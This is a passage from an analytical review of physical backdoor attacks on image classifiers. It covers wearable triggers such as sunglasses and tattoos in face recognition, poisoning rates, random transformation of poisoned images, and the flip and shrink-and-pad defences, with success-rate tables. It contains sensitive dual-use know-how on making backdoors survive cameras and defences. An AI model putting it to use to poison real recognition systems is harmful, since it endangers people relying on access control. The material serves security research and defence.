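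In all these tests, the model had learned the square in one fixed position and size, and nothing in its training taught it to respond to the same square elsewhere or half as large. Pasquini and Böhme therefore end by asking how much of the loss an attacker could prevent by transforming the trigger in the poisoned training images. Later experiments took up this question for face recognition.

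## Seven everyday objects worn by ten volunteers, 2021

Wenger and colleagues tested objects that anyone can buy, unlike the square in the webcam test, which Liu and colleagues had designed for one particular model. The seven objects were sunglasses, a bandana, clip-on earrings, coloured dot stickers, white tape and two temporary face tattoos, one an outline and one filled in. They photographed ten volunteers with and without each object. Six of the objects made a face classifier choose the target identity in nearly every test photo, but the earrings worked less well. They had released a first version of the study, with nine objects, in 2020 and published the final version in 2021. The two versions describe the photos differently, which later led to a dispute about how realistic the test was.

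### 3,205 photos

The final collection has 535 photos without any of the objects and 2,670 with one, all taken with the same model of phone. The attacker can only supply data, but in the main test that data includes photos of all ten people wearing the object, each labelled as the target identity.

Wenger and colleagues started from three networks already trained to recognise faces: VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50. They replaced each network's last layer with one that classifies photos among the ten volunteers, and retrained only the last two layers. They used about 428 clean photos for training, so a poisoning rate of 25% means adding roughly 143 photos of people wearing the object. If the seven objects had equal shares of the collection, around 240 photos of each remained for testing, whereas Chen and colleagues had 25 for each pair of glasses.

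The new design also fixes a flaw in the 2017 test, where every camera photo in the training set was labelled with the target's name. In the 2021 test, the clean and poisoned photos show the same people and come from the same kind of phone, so a network couldn't identify the poisoned ones just by recognising that they were phone photos.

The 2017 test was better in another respect, because Chen and colleagues always tested someone whose photos they had left out of training. Wenger and colleagues drew the poisoned training photos at random from the whole group, about 14 per volunteer. Their results therefore apply to new photos of people whom the training photos already showed wearing the object, and don't show what happens when someone who wasn't in the training photos puts it on.

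### Results on three networks

At a poisoning rate of 25%, Wenger and colleagues report these attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
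| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |
| No backdoor | 10% (100%) | 10% (100%) | 10% (99%) |

Each figure is an average over ten runs, with a different volunteer as the target each time. The 10% in the bottom row is the rate expected without a backdoor, since there are ten possible targets. The test photos seem to include the target's own, but leaving them out would hardly change the high figures and would lower the earrings' 69% to about 66%.

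A digital square edited into the images succeeded in 91% of tests on VGG16, 98% on DenseNet and 100% on ResNet50, so most of the real objects did about as well as an edited trigger under these conditions.

Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is fair for VGG16 with the six successful objects. On ResNet50, however, the dots and both tattoos reduced it from 99% to 90%, and an owner who knew what accuracy to expect might well notice the drop.

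On VGG16, attack success with the six objects rose quickly with the poisoning rate and levelled off at 98% or more. Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to poison 15–25% of the training data, a far larger share than in the 2017 experiments. They also varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. The learning rates that worked for the clean photos also worked for planting the backdoor. This matters because a data-only attacker has to accept the owner's settings.

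### Why the earrings did worse

Small size doesn't seem to explain why the earrings worked less well, because the tattoos are also small and succeeded in 99% of tests on VGG16. Inconsistent appearance doesn't explain it either. Earrings swing and hair covers them, so they look different from photo to photo. But when Wenger and colleagues edited identical, fully visible earrings onto everyone's ears in the first version of the study, success fell to 41%.

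They then looked at class activation maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's answer. For a model with an earring backdoor, the maps highlighted the face whether or not the person wore earrings. This suggested that the model made little use of the areas next to the face.

To test the idea, they used image editing to place an earring at different distances and angles from the centre of the face, and trained three models for each position. The attack success rate fell as the earring moved outwards. They also compared three objects on the face and away from it, training new VGG16 models for each case:

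| Object | Success on the face | Success off the face | Clean accuracy on the face | Clean accuracy off the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |

The evidence that position mattered is strong. The same earrings worked almost perfectly in the middle of the face, and the sunglasses lost much of their effect when moved away from it.

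The training method probably explains part of the result. Only the last two layers learned from the poisoned photos. The earlier layers had learned to tell faces apart, and the space beside the face is of little use for that, so they may have passed on only a weak signal from the earrings. An owner who retrained the whole network might get a different result.

A success rate of 69% or 81% for triggers off the face would be alarming in any access system, although Wenger and colleagues say that these triggers fail. The damage to clean accuracy may be the greater problem for an attacker. Raising the poisoning rate to 40% brought the earrings to 80% success on VGG16 but lowered clean accuracy to 75%. On DenseNet, objects off the face had success rates of 86–100%, but clean accuracy was only 63–82%. A model that gets so many ordinary photos wrong is unlikely to pass its owner's tests. Some of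 those successes may not depend on the object, because Pasquini and Böhme had found that when a poisoned model makes an error, it tends to choose the target.

### Hats, headbands and other sunglasses

In the 2020 version of the study, Wenger and colleagues found a real counterpart to the blue hat in the invented office. They photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, such as masks, scarves and headbands, and tested the photos on the backdoored models. More than half of these accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that activated it most often.

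The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photos. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and trained new models, all 15 pairs produced the target identity every time.

Correctly labelled photos of people in glasses had evidently taught the models to distinguish one pair from another. This may also be why the wrong glasses never worked in Chen and colleagues' test, since their 1,283 people presumably included many who wore glasses. A trigger that any hat can imitate is risky for an attacker, because someone will probably investigate if the system keeps mistaking employees in hats for the same colleague.

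### Blur, compression and noise

Wenger and colleagues next used software to blur the test photos, compress them as JPEGs and add random noise, each at a range of strengths. They did not retrain the models. With the sunglasses and the bandana, the attack success rate stayed high even when clean accuracy had visibly dropped. For some of the smaller objects, both fell together. Poor image quality therefore offers little protection, because photos bad enough to disable the backdoor may also be too bad for the system to recognise staff.

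Wenger and colleagues drew more cautious conclusions from similar tests in the 2020 version. Noise reduced attack success more than clean accuracy, especially for the tattoos and a sticker, and they expected most objects other than the bandana to fail unless the owner's system rejected low-quality images. They also used Photoshop to darken or brighten the photos in nine steps, which made little difference.

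All these changes affect the whole picture evenly. A lamp to one side of a face can put half of a tattoo in shadow, which a uniform change in brightness doesn't imitate. None of the tests moved, shrank or covered the object either, although Pasquini and Böhme had found these changes the most harmful.

### Poison in ten of 75 identities

An attacker may not be able to add photos of everyone in a training set. Wenger and colleagues give the example of a crowd worker who contributes only part of the data. They simulated this by combining photos of their ten volunteers with photos of 65 public figures from the PubFig dataset. The attacker could poison only the volunteers' photos, and the target was always one of the public figures. The attacker poisoned a quarter of the photos they contributed, so less than a quarter of the whole training set was poisoned.

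On VGG16, the sunglasses succeeded in 100% of tests, the filled-in tattoo in 99%, the bandana in 98% and the outline tattoo in 97%. The dots reached 85% and the white tape 68%, and both varied considerably between targets. Clean accuracy was between 96% and 100%.

This arrangement is more realistic than the main test because the attacker needs no photos of the target and can recruit friends to wear the object. But the test photos were again of the ten volunteers, so the experiment can't show whether the system would mistake one of the other 64 public figures for the target if they wore the sunglasses. Those public figures are more like a stranger at the door than the volunteers are, because the volunteers helped poison the data.

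### Edited objects in training, real objects in the test

Chen and colleagues had concluded that an attacker needs real photos of people wearing the trigger. To test whether edited photos are enough, Wenger and colleagues inserted pictures of sunglasses or a bandana into clean photos and trained models at poisoning rates of up to 40%. They then tested the models on images with edited objects and images with real ones. The attack's success rate on real objects closely tracked its rate on edited ones, and both were high.

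Several differences between the studies could explain why this result conflicts with the 2017 one. Chen and colleagues used much lower poisoning rates, often made the edited glasses faint, and put them on strangers' faces. Wenger and colleagues had only ten people to tell apart, and the same people appeared in the edited training photos and the real test photos. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time in the two set-ups.

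The experiment is also the best evidence that the models had learned the object itself. If the volunteers put on the objects in separate sessions, the poisoned photos in the main test may have differed from the clean ones in clothing or background, and a network could have used those differences. An edited photo keeps the original's clothing and background and differs in the inserted object. The real sunglasses and bandana still activated the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the smaller objects.

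The need to stage photographs is a weak barrier for an insider. Editing photos may be enough, and later work reduced the effort in other ways. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a search for possible trigger objects already in public photo collections. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) uses generative AI to insert objects into images automatically.

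### The owner's random changes

A few hundred photos is a small training set for a network, so Wenger and colleagues used data augmentation, as many developers would. They flipped images from left to right, rotated them by up to 30 degrees, and shifted them by up to 10% of their width or height. In the experiment, the model's owner makes these changes without knowing that any photos are poisoned, so they apply to clean and poisoned photos alike.

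Augmentation may have helped the backdoor survive in new photos. A model trained with it is also trained on images in which the sunglasses are tilted and off-centre, always labelled with the target's name, so it can learn to respond to them in a range of positions. Pasquini and Böhme's model had learned its square in only one position. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) supports this reasoning, reporting that most existing backdoors are vulnerable to changes in the trigger and that transforming the poisoned images in training reduces the problem.

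An attacker who controls only the training data can't make the training program apply random changes, but here the owner's program applied them anyway. An attack that benefits from such changes can therefore work without control over training if the owner happens to choose suitable ones.

Augmentation can also damage a backdoor. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) compared training with and without random flips and crops on CIFAR-10. Augmentation made the attack ineffective when a small pattern was placed in one corner of the image, but improved it when the pattern was in all four corners. A crop can remove a single corner, while a pattern in every corner remains at least partly visible and looks the same after a flip.

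Sunglasses have similar advantages because they sit in the middle of the face, where a flip hardly changes them and a 10% shift doesn't push them out of the picture. Earrings sit nearer the edge, so the shifts may have contributed to their poor results.

Other kinds of augmentation may be less favourable to an attacker. *Just Rotate it* (2022) cites earlier work in which mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, greatly weakened backdoors that use a patch as the trigger. It also reports that none of the standard models it surveyed used rotation, so another model owner might well choose different augmentation from Wenger and colleagues. They report no comparison without the flips, rotations and shifts, so how much these contributed to their high success rates is unknown.

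### Ideal conditions or varied ones?

Xue, He and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* that Wenger and colleagues tested their objects only under ideal conditions, with the wearer facing the camera at a suitable distance. They add that the test photos were extremely similar to the poisoned training photos. Wenger and colleagues, however, describe "a wide range of environmental settings", indoors and outdoors, with different backgrounds.

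Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the study's two versions. Xue and colleagues cite the 2020 version, which describes its main photos as straight-on, well-lit headshots taken under ideal conditions. The final version emphasises the varied settings, but it also calls both the volunteers' photos and those in PubFig "mostly straight-on, well-lit headshots". The two descriptions are compatible, because someone can face the camera in good light in a kitchen, an office or a park, and the background will change much more than the view of the face.

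Xue and colleagues are largely right about the similarity between the training and test photos. Wenger and colleagues split a single collection at random, so both parts show the same people wearing the same object. In one supplementary test, on video with new backgrounds, the bandana backdoor still succeeded 95% of the time. This suggests that it didn't depend on familiar surroundings, although a bandana is also one of the largest objects in the study.

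The design is well suited to comparing objects and positions because the people, cameras and training procedure stayed the same. The finding that sunglasses work better on the face than off it doesn't depend on how realistic the photos were, but the success rates of 98–100% do. Those rates apply to familiar wearers who mostly faced the camera in good light, and they could be much lower for a door camera that films people from above or in the dark.

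Xue and colleagues' results suggest how much complex physical conditions might weaken an attack when training doesn't simulate them. They trained a model on poisoned photos of people in black-framed glasses. The attack succeeded in 96% of photos taken under simple conditions and 9% of those taken under complex ones, including changes of angle, distance and lighting. Each figure is an average over five targets, with 20 photos per setting. They don't mention any ordinary augmentation by the model's owner in this comparison, so the success rate might not have dropped as far on Wenger and colleagues' models, which were trained on flipped, rotated and shifted photos.

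## Randomly transforming the poisoned images during training, 2021

Pasquini and Böhme ended by asking how much an attacker could gain from transforming the trigger in the poisoned training images. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, tried this on small pictures of animals and vehicles. When the trigger looked the same in every poisoned image, moving it two or three pixels in the test images cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. When they randomly flipped, shrank and shifted the poisoned images during training, the attack almost always worked despite such changes to the test images. A shorter version of the study, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, appeared in 2021. The evidence from edited images is good, but the study included no faces, and its camera test used only a handful of photos and reported no success rate.

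### A square that never moved

Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Their trigger was a 3-by-3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner. It was a static trigger, meaning that its appearance and position were identical in every poisoned image. They added it to a quarter of the training images, labelled those images as the target class, and trained two networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The training program shifted the images by up to four pixels, a common form of augmentation, but it added the square afterwards, so the square stayed in the same position.

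The attack succeeded on 100% of test images with the square in its usual corner. Moving the square two or three pixels, less than 10% of the width of the picture, brought the success rate below 50%. The rate also fell sharply as the grey pixels got darker, but making them lighter, even pure white, did not reduce it.

The small square makes the backdoor look more fragile than a larger trigger would. A 3-pixel square that moves three pixels no longer overlaps its old position. The square in Pasquini and Böhme's tests was about 59 pixels wide, so after the same shift it would still cover 95% of its original area, and their attack even worked better after some shifts towards the centre. The two or three pixels therefore can't be converted into how far someone's glasses can slip before the attack fails.

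### Why a shift can hide the trigger

The networks were trained to respond to the square in the corner, but no training image, clean or poisoned, had the square anywhere else. A network that responds to the square everywhere would therefore fit the training data as well as one that responds to it only in the corner.

Both networks are convolutional, which means they slide the same small filters over the whole picture, so a filter that detects the square in one place also detects it in another. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain why this isn't enough to ensure the first outcome. Most convolutional networks, including VGG-Face in the webcam study, repeatedly reduce the resolution of their internal picture, and a filter's response to the square can be lost if it falls on a position that the network discards.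 Across several standard networks, Azulay and Weiss found that a single-pixel change could alter the answer for up to 30% of images, depending on how they made the change.

A network can also learn where in the picture something is. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed identical patches in the top left or bottom right of an image and tested whether a network with one convolutional layer could tell the two cases apart. It could, with perfect accuracy, because filters behave differently at the edge of a picture, where they extend past the available pixels. In a deeper network the effect reached 128 pixels from the edge. Every pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture is within 16 pixels of an edge, and the trigger was right in a corner.

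Biscione and Bowers (2021) tested the consequence directly in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* by training networks on small items that always appeared at the left of a black canvas, then moving the items elsewhere. Most networks without earlier training were highly accurate only at the trained location, and their accuracy dropped after a short shift. VGG16 did no better than chance across the whole canvas. Only DenseNet-121 tolerated the moves fairly well without help. But all the networks could learn to tolerate shifts, in some cases just from training on simple items scattered over the canvas. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) likewise found that augmentation mattered more than network design.

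Earlier training on ImageNet, a large photo collection, also made the networks in Biscione and Bowers's tests more tolerant of new locations. Wenger and colleagues started from networks that already recognised faces, which may cope with a displaced trigger better than networks trained only on CIFAR-10. Findings from CIFAR-10 may therefore not apply to face recognition.

Li and colleagues also looked at which pixels most influenced their networks' predictions. With the square in its usual place, these were mainly the square's own pixels. After they shrank and shifted the whole picture, the influential pixels lay mostly on the object instead, and the activity inside the network resembled its activity on a clean picture. The network seems to have failed to detect the displaced square at all, rather than detecting it and then not predicting the target class.

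### Transforming test images as a defence

A model's owner doesn't know what the trigger looks like, but can move it by moving the whole picture. Li and colleagues proposed two ways to do this before the model classifies an image. One flips the picture left to right. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks it by a few pixels and places it at a random position within a black frame of the original size. For these tests they made the square black and white and chose "deer" as the target class.

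Flipping the images cut the success rate of the BadNets attack from 100% to 1.1% on VGG-19 and 0.8% on ResNet-34. This is about as low as it could go, because VGG-19 misclassified 8.1% of clean images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.9% of images would be classified as deer, the target class, without any trigger. Flipping lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Shrinking the images by four pixels cut the attack's success rate to 1.6% on VGG-19 and 1.5% on ResNet-34, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 and 2.7 points, respectively.

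Shrinking the images by only two pixels was less reliable. The attack still succeeded 22.7% of the time on VGG-19 and 14.9% on ResNet-34, probably in large part by chance. An image that is two pixels smaller fits into the frame in nine positions, one of which leaves the square in its old corner. An image that is four pixels smaller fits in 25 positions, so the square stays in its corner only 4% of the time if all are equally likely. The measured success rates after a four-pixel shrink were below 4%, which suggests that resizing also spoils the pattern.

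Flipping failed completely against one attack, the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Its trigger is the four-corner pattern, which a flip leaves unchanged. On VGG-19, the attack succeeded on 95.6% of the unflipped images and 95.7% of the flipped ones, while shrinking the images by four pixels reduced its success rate to 3.7%. A pair of glasses in the middle of a face is also nearly symmetrical, so flipping would probably be a poor defence against the triggers in the photo tests.

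Changing colours or adding noise didn't stop the attack either. Li and colleagues added so much random noise that ResNet-34 recognised only 36.4% of clean pictures, and the BadNets attack still succeeded every time. Randomly changing the brightness of the whole picture by up to 40% had no effect on the attack. Dimming the grey square alone had disabled it, but a white square that loses 40% of its brightness is still lighter than that grey one was, and the rest of the picture darkens too. Wenger and colleagues had also found that darkening whole photos made little difference.

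Later tests of shrinking and padding are less favourable. In *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026), which used a 6 by 6 pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the success rate of BadNets only from 100% to 49.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 69.9%. On a traffic-sign dataset, clean accuracy fell from an average of 93% to 8%. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) reports that the method takes only 3 to 5 milliseconds per image, but that its results vary greatly between attacks and datasets.

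The networks in the original study had an advantage that may explain part of the difference. Their augmentation shifted clean pictures by up to four pixels and filled the gaps with black, so they had already trained on images with black edges. The trigger square was added after augmentation, so it stayed in place. An attacker who only supplies data can't arrange that order. The square is already in the image file when the owner's program shifts or flips the picture, so the network trains on displaced squares too. An owner who flips images during training would then get little protection from flipping them again at test time.

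### Transforming poisoned images as an attack

An attacker can use the same finding the other way round. If the network fails on a displaced trigger because it never trained on one, displaced triggers should go into the training data. Li and colleagues therefore apply a random transformation $T$ to each poisoned image before the network trains on it. In the notation used earlier for ordinary poisoning, where θ stands for the network's weights, $x'_j$ for a poisoned image and $y_t$ for the target label, training now minimises

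$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\ell(\theta, T(x'_j), y_t)\big]$$

Only the second sum has changed. Here $\mathbb{E}_{T}$ is the average over all possible transformations. A poisoned image now adds little to the total only if the network gives the target label for most of its transformed versions. In the experiments, $T$ randomly flipped the image, shrank it by a random amount of up to four pixels, and placed it at a random position in a black frame.

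Calculating that average exactly would mean running the network on every version of every poisoned image at each step. Instead, each time a poisoned image comes up, one transformation is drawn at random and the network trains on that version alone. A single draw can be unrepresentative, but the draws average out over many small training steps. Training made 164 passes through the data for VGG-19 and 300 for ResNet-34. If pictures shrink by whole pixels, the flips, sizes and positions combine into 110 versions, so most versions of each poisoned image would come up at some point.

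### From a point to a region

A toy example shows what this changes. The "picture" is a strip of five pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A clean strip is entirely black, and the trigger is one grey pixel with brightness 0.5. The model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 4 to get a score $s$. It then converts $s$ into a probability of the target class, $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

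All five weights start at zero. At each training step, a weight changes in proportion to the brightness of its pixel, so a weight whose pixel is always black never changes. If the grey pixel is always in position 5, only the fifth weight grows. Suppose it reaches 16. The trigger then gives a score of 16 × 0.5 − 4 = 4, or a probability of 98%. If the same grey pixel is in position 4 instead, its weight is zero, so the score is −4 and the probability is 2%, the same as for a clean strip.

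Now suppose training places the grey pixel at random in position 3, 4 or 5. Each of these weights grows to 16, and the model gives the following probabilities:

| Grey pixel in the test strip | Trained on position 5 only | Trained on positions 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 5, brightness 0.5 | 98% | 98% |
| Position 4, brightness 0.5 | 2% | 98% |
| Position 3, brightness 0.5 | 2% | 98% |
| Position 2, brightness 0.5 | 2% | 2% |
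| Position 5, brightness 0.2 | 31% | 31% |
| Position 5, brightness 1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Static training taught the model to recognise the trigger at one position, and random training extended this to a range of three. The range ends abruptly at position 2, which never occurred in training. Varying the position didn't help the model recognise a dimmer trigger. For it to respond to a brightness of 0.2 with the same confidence, the weights would have to reach 40, which would happen only if training also included dim triggers. The last two rows reproduce the one-sided effect of colour in the CIFAR-10 tests, where a darker square failed and a lighter one worked. Real networks are far more complicated, so this agreement makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

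### Success restored, within limits

Li and colleagues compared static and randomly transformed versions of three attacks. Besides BadNets and the label-consistent attack, they used a faint version of the corner square, which makes up only 20% of each pixel's value. The table gives the attack success rates on VGG-19:

| Attack | Training | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels |
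|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Static | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| BadNets | Random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint square | Static | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Faint square | Random | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Label-consistent | Static | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Label-consistent | Random | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

For BadNets and the faint square, random transformations during training removed the weakness almost entirely, including on ResNet-34. However, the test favours the attacker because the defences used the same flips and shrinks as the training. When the test images shrank by more than the four pixels used in training, the attack's success rate dropped dramatically. An owner could therefore shrink images further than the attacker expected, with some loss of accuracy on clean images. At a camera, the equivalent would be a trigger that is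 smaller or further out of place than any in the training images.

With random transformations, the label-consistent attack's success rate on VGG-19 without a defence fell from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this to its smaller number of poisoned images. The attack poisons a quarter of the target class, or only 2.5% of the whole training set, and a more variable trigger needs more examples. Success fell further as they widened the range of shrinking. This matters for any claim that an attack is robust and needs few poisoned images, because covering a wider range of conditions requires more of them.

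In these comparisons, Li and colleagues also transformed the clean training images. Otherwise the black frame would have appeared on many more poisoned pictures than clean ones, and the network might have learned it as a second trigger. A defence that adds a black frame would then have activated the backdoor even without the original trigger. The precaution was sensible, because a transformation alone can serve as a trigger. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) later built a backdoor whose only trigger is rotating the picture to a particular angle.

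An attacker who can only supply training data couldn't apply a new random transformation on every pass, and would have to transform each poisoned image once and save the result. If a quarter of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were poisoned, one random draw per image would produce each of the 110 versions dozens of times. With 57 poisoned images, the number in one of Chen and colleagues' attacks, at least 53 versions would be missing. New draws on every pass therefore help most when the attacker has few images.

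The owner's augmentation may also supply some of these transformations, as in Wenger and colleagues' experiment. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* showed that flips and crops during training can ruin a trigger pattern in one corner of the image. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) reports a much smaller loss for BadNets, whose success rate on VGG16 fell from 95.0% to 90.9% when training included random crops and to 89.0% with random rotations. A network can therefore learn the backdoor from images that keep changing, though these figures don't measure how well the trigger works in new positions.

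### The same average in adversarial examples

Training over random transformations closely resembles an earlier method for making adversarial examples. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had the same problem as the designers of backdoors. A computed change that fooled a classifier often stopped working when the camera angle or the light changed. Their solution, *expectation over transformation*, was to find an image $x'$ that works on average over a chosen set of transformations:

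$$\min_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\ell(\theta, T(x'), y_t)\big]$$

with a further condition that keeps $x'$ close to the original picture. The expression in brackets is the one in the backdoor objective. What differs is the quantity under "min". Athalye and colleagues hold the network's weights θ fixed and adjust the image, whereas a backdoor attacker leaves the trigger as it is and lets training adjust the weights. They also use the same shortcut, drawing new transformations at every step. Li and colleagues don't cite that work in the longer version of their study, so they may have arrived at the idea separately.

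Expectation over transformation also requires detailed access to the finished model, which a backdoor attacker doesn't need. Athalye and colleagues found that robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible change to the image. The label-consistent results suggest that for a backdoor it requires more poisoned images.

Athalye and colleagues also warn that their method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range of transformations, and the shrinking tests showed this limit. They had already concluded that randomly transforming the input is not a secure defence, because an attacker can include those transformations in the calculation. The flip and shrink-and-pad defences failed in the same way once the attacker flipped and shrank the poisoned training images.

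### Printed pictures, near and far

For the camera test, Li and colleagues added the square to some CIFAR-10 test images, printed them and photographed the prints from near and far. They did the same with a few pictures unlike anything in the training set. The network with random training classified every photo shown in the paper as a deer, while the network with static training labeled them all correctly.

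They don't report how many photos they took, so a reader can't work out a success rate or tell whether the published photos are typical. They mention varying only the distance, not the light or the angle. They also don't describe how they cropped the photos and reduced them to 32 by 32 pixels, which is necessary before a network of this kind can classify them. A crop that is slightly too wide or off-centre would move the square by the two or three pixels that had already weakened the static attack in edited images. The photos may therefore just repeat the digital result, and they give little information about the effects of printing or lighting.

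The 2021 work lacked a physical test like the one by Athalye and colleagues, who 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photos of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photos and the baseball as an espresso in 59. Those rates are lower than the 100% in the CIFAR-10 tables, but they are much more informative about how well an attack works through a camera.

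Li and colleagues' survey goes too far in saying the 2021 work demonstrated that existing digital attacks fail in the physical world. A real Post-it note had worked on Gu and colleagues' stop sign, though in only one photo, and Pasquini and Böhme's printed square had done about as well as a digital one in the same place. There is more support for the narrower claim that a static trigger is unreliable when its position or angle changes. In a test with printed stickers, *BadCLIP++* (2026) found that BadNets was much weaker when the sticker was at an angle or the target was off-centre.

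The random transformations in the CIFAR-10 experiments included only mirroring and changes in size and position. A real face can also turn away from the camera or be lit from one side. Later attacks used a wider range of changes. *DETOUR* (2026), an attack on object detectors, uses a mug as the trigger and varies its viewing angle, size and position, and a study of faces added changes in brightness and noise.

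## Five simulated physical conditions tested on VGGFace, 2021–2022

Xue and colleagues randomly transformed poisoned face photos during training and tested the resulting classifier with a camera. A classifier trained on untransformed poisoned photos recognised people wearing the trigger as the target identity in only 5–11% of photos taken under difficult conditions, such as an unusual angle or poor light. With the transformations, the success rate rose to 75–82%. That gain is too large to be due to chance, but the trigger may not account for all of it. The researchers transformed only the poisoned images and report no test photos without the trigger, so the model may have learned to associate unusual angles and lighting themselves with the target.

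### A coin toss at every pass

Xue and colleagues call their method PTB, short for "physical transformations for backdoors". The attacker photographs several people wearing the trigger, crops and scales the photos to look like the clean training images, labels them with the target's name and adds them to the training set. Each time the training program reaches one of these photos, there is a 50% chance that it transforms the photo first. The network therefore trains on

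$$p\,T(x'_j) + (1-p)\,x'_j$$

where $x'_j$ is a poisoned photo, $T$ is a set of random changes, and $p$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The formula looks like a blend of two pictures, but because $p$ is never a fraction, the network gets either the transformed photo or the original. This is the same average over transformations that Li and colleagues used, except that half the weight stays on the unaltered photo.

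$T$ combines five changes:

| Change | What it imitates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The wearer standing nearer to the camera or farther away | Scaling by 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Viewing angle | A camera to one side of the face, above it or below it | 0 to 90 degrees, horizontally and vertically |
| Rotation within the picture | The wearer tilting their head towards a shoulder | No range given |
| Brightness | Stronger or weaker light | No range given |
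| Gaussian noise (a small random error in every pixel) | Errors from the camera and from image processing | No range given |

The scaling covers only a modest change in distance, equivalent to moving someone photographed one metre from the camera to between 83 centimetres and 1.25 metres away. The range of viewing angles is much wider, perhaps too wide at its limit, since a flat picture turned by 90 degrees would shrink to a line.

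Half the presentations are unaltered so that the backdoor also works under normal conditions. Xue and colleagues didn't test other proportions. They say work on physical adversarial examples inspired the method, and they cite the study that introduced expectation over transformation.

The paper describes an attacker who poisons the training data, but applying new random changes at every pass requires control over the training process. The experiments trained for 30 passes through the data, so 50 poisoned photos would be used 1,500 times in total, and about 750 of those times the network would train on a newly transformed version. An attacker who could only alter the data could make 750 transformed photos in advance, but each would count as another poisoned image.

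### One hundred people and 20 photos per setting

The clean images came from YouTube Aligned Faces, the collection that Chen and colleagues had used. Xue and colleagues picked 100 people at random and took 100 training images and 20 test images of each, for a total of 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. They retrained the last three layers of a VGGFace network that other researchers had trained. Before any attack, its clean accuracy was 96.33%.

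A photo counted as a success if the model classified it as the target. Xue and colleagues do not mention a minimum confidence. The model is a closed-set classifier with 100 possible names, so random guessing would produce the target 1% of the time.

The triggers were a black square, a black triangle and a pair of black-framed glasses. The square measured 6 by 6 centimetres, a little under half the width of an adult face, and the wearer had it stuck to their forehead. In a further test it was on the chin. (The researchers write that they pasted all three triggers on the forehead area, so it is unclear whether anyone wore the glasses in the normal way.)

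They photographed the wearer in what they call simple scenes, where physical conditions don't interfere with the trigger, and complex scenes, where conditions are difficult. The difficult conditions they discuss are changes in angle, distance and lighting. They took 20 photos for each setting, and repeated the whole process five times, from planting the backdoor to testing it, with a different target each time.

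The reported results don't show how many of the 20 complex photos were dark, distant or taken from the side. An 80% success rate could mean that the attack usually worked under every condition, or that it always worked under most conditions and never under the rest. Someone deciding where to put a door camera would need to know which of these happened.

### Success with and without PTB

The table gives the average attack success rates over the five targets:

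| Trigger | Simple, without PTB | Simple, with PTB | Complex, without PTB | Complex, with PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on the forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |
| Square on the chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |

The backdoor worked well in simple scenes without any simulation, as it had in Wenger and colleagues' photos. Training on transformed images didn't reduce its success in these scenes, and may have slightly increased it for the square.

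In complex scenes, the attack almost always failed without PTB and usually worked with it. Averages can hide large differences between targets, but here the lowest and highest results support the same conclusion:

| Trigger in complex scenes | Range over five targets, without PTB | Range over five targets, with PTB |
|---|---|---|
| Square on the forehead | 0–25% | 65–90% |
| Triangle | 0–35% | 60–95% |
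| Glasses | 0–20% | 70–90% |
| Square on the chin | 0–30% | 65–85% |

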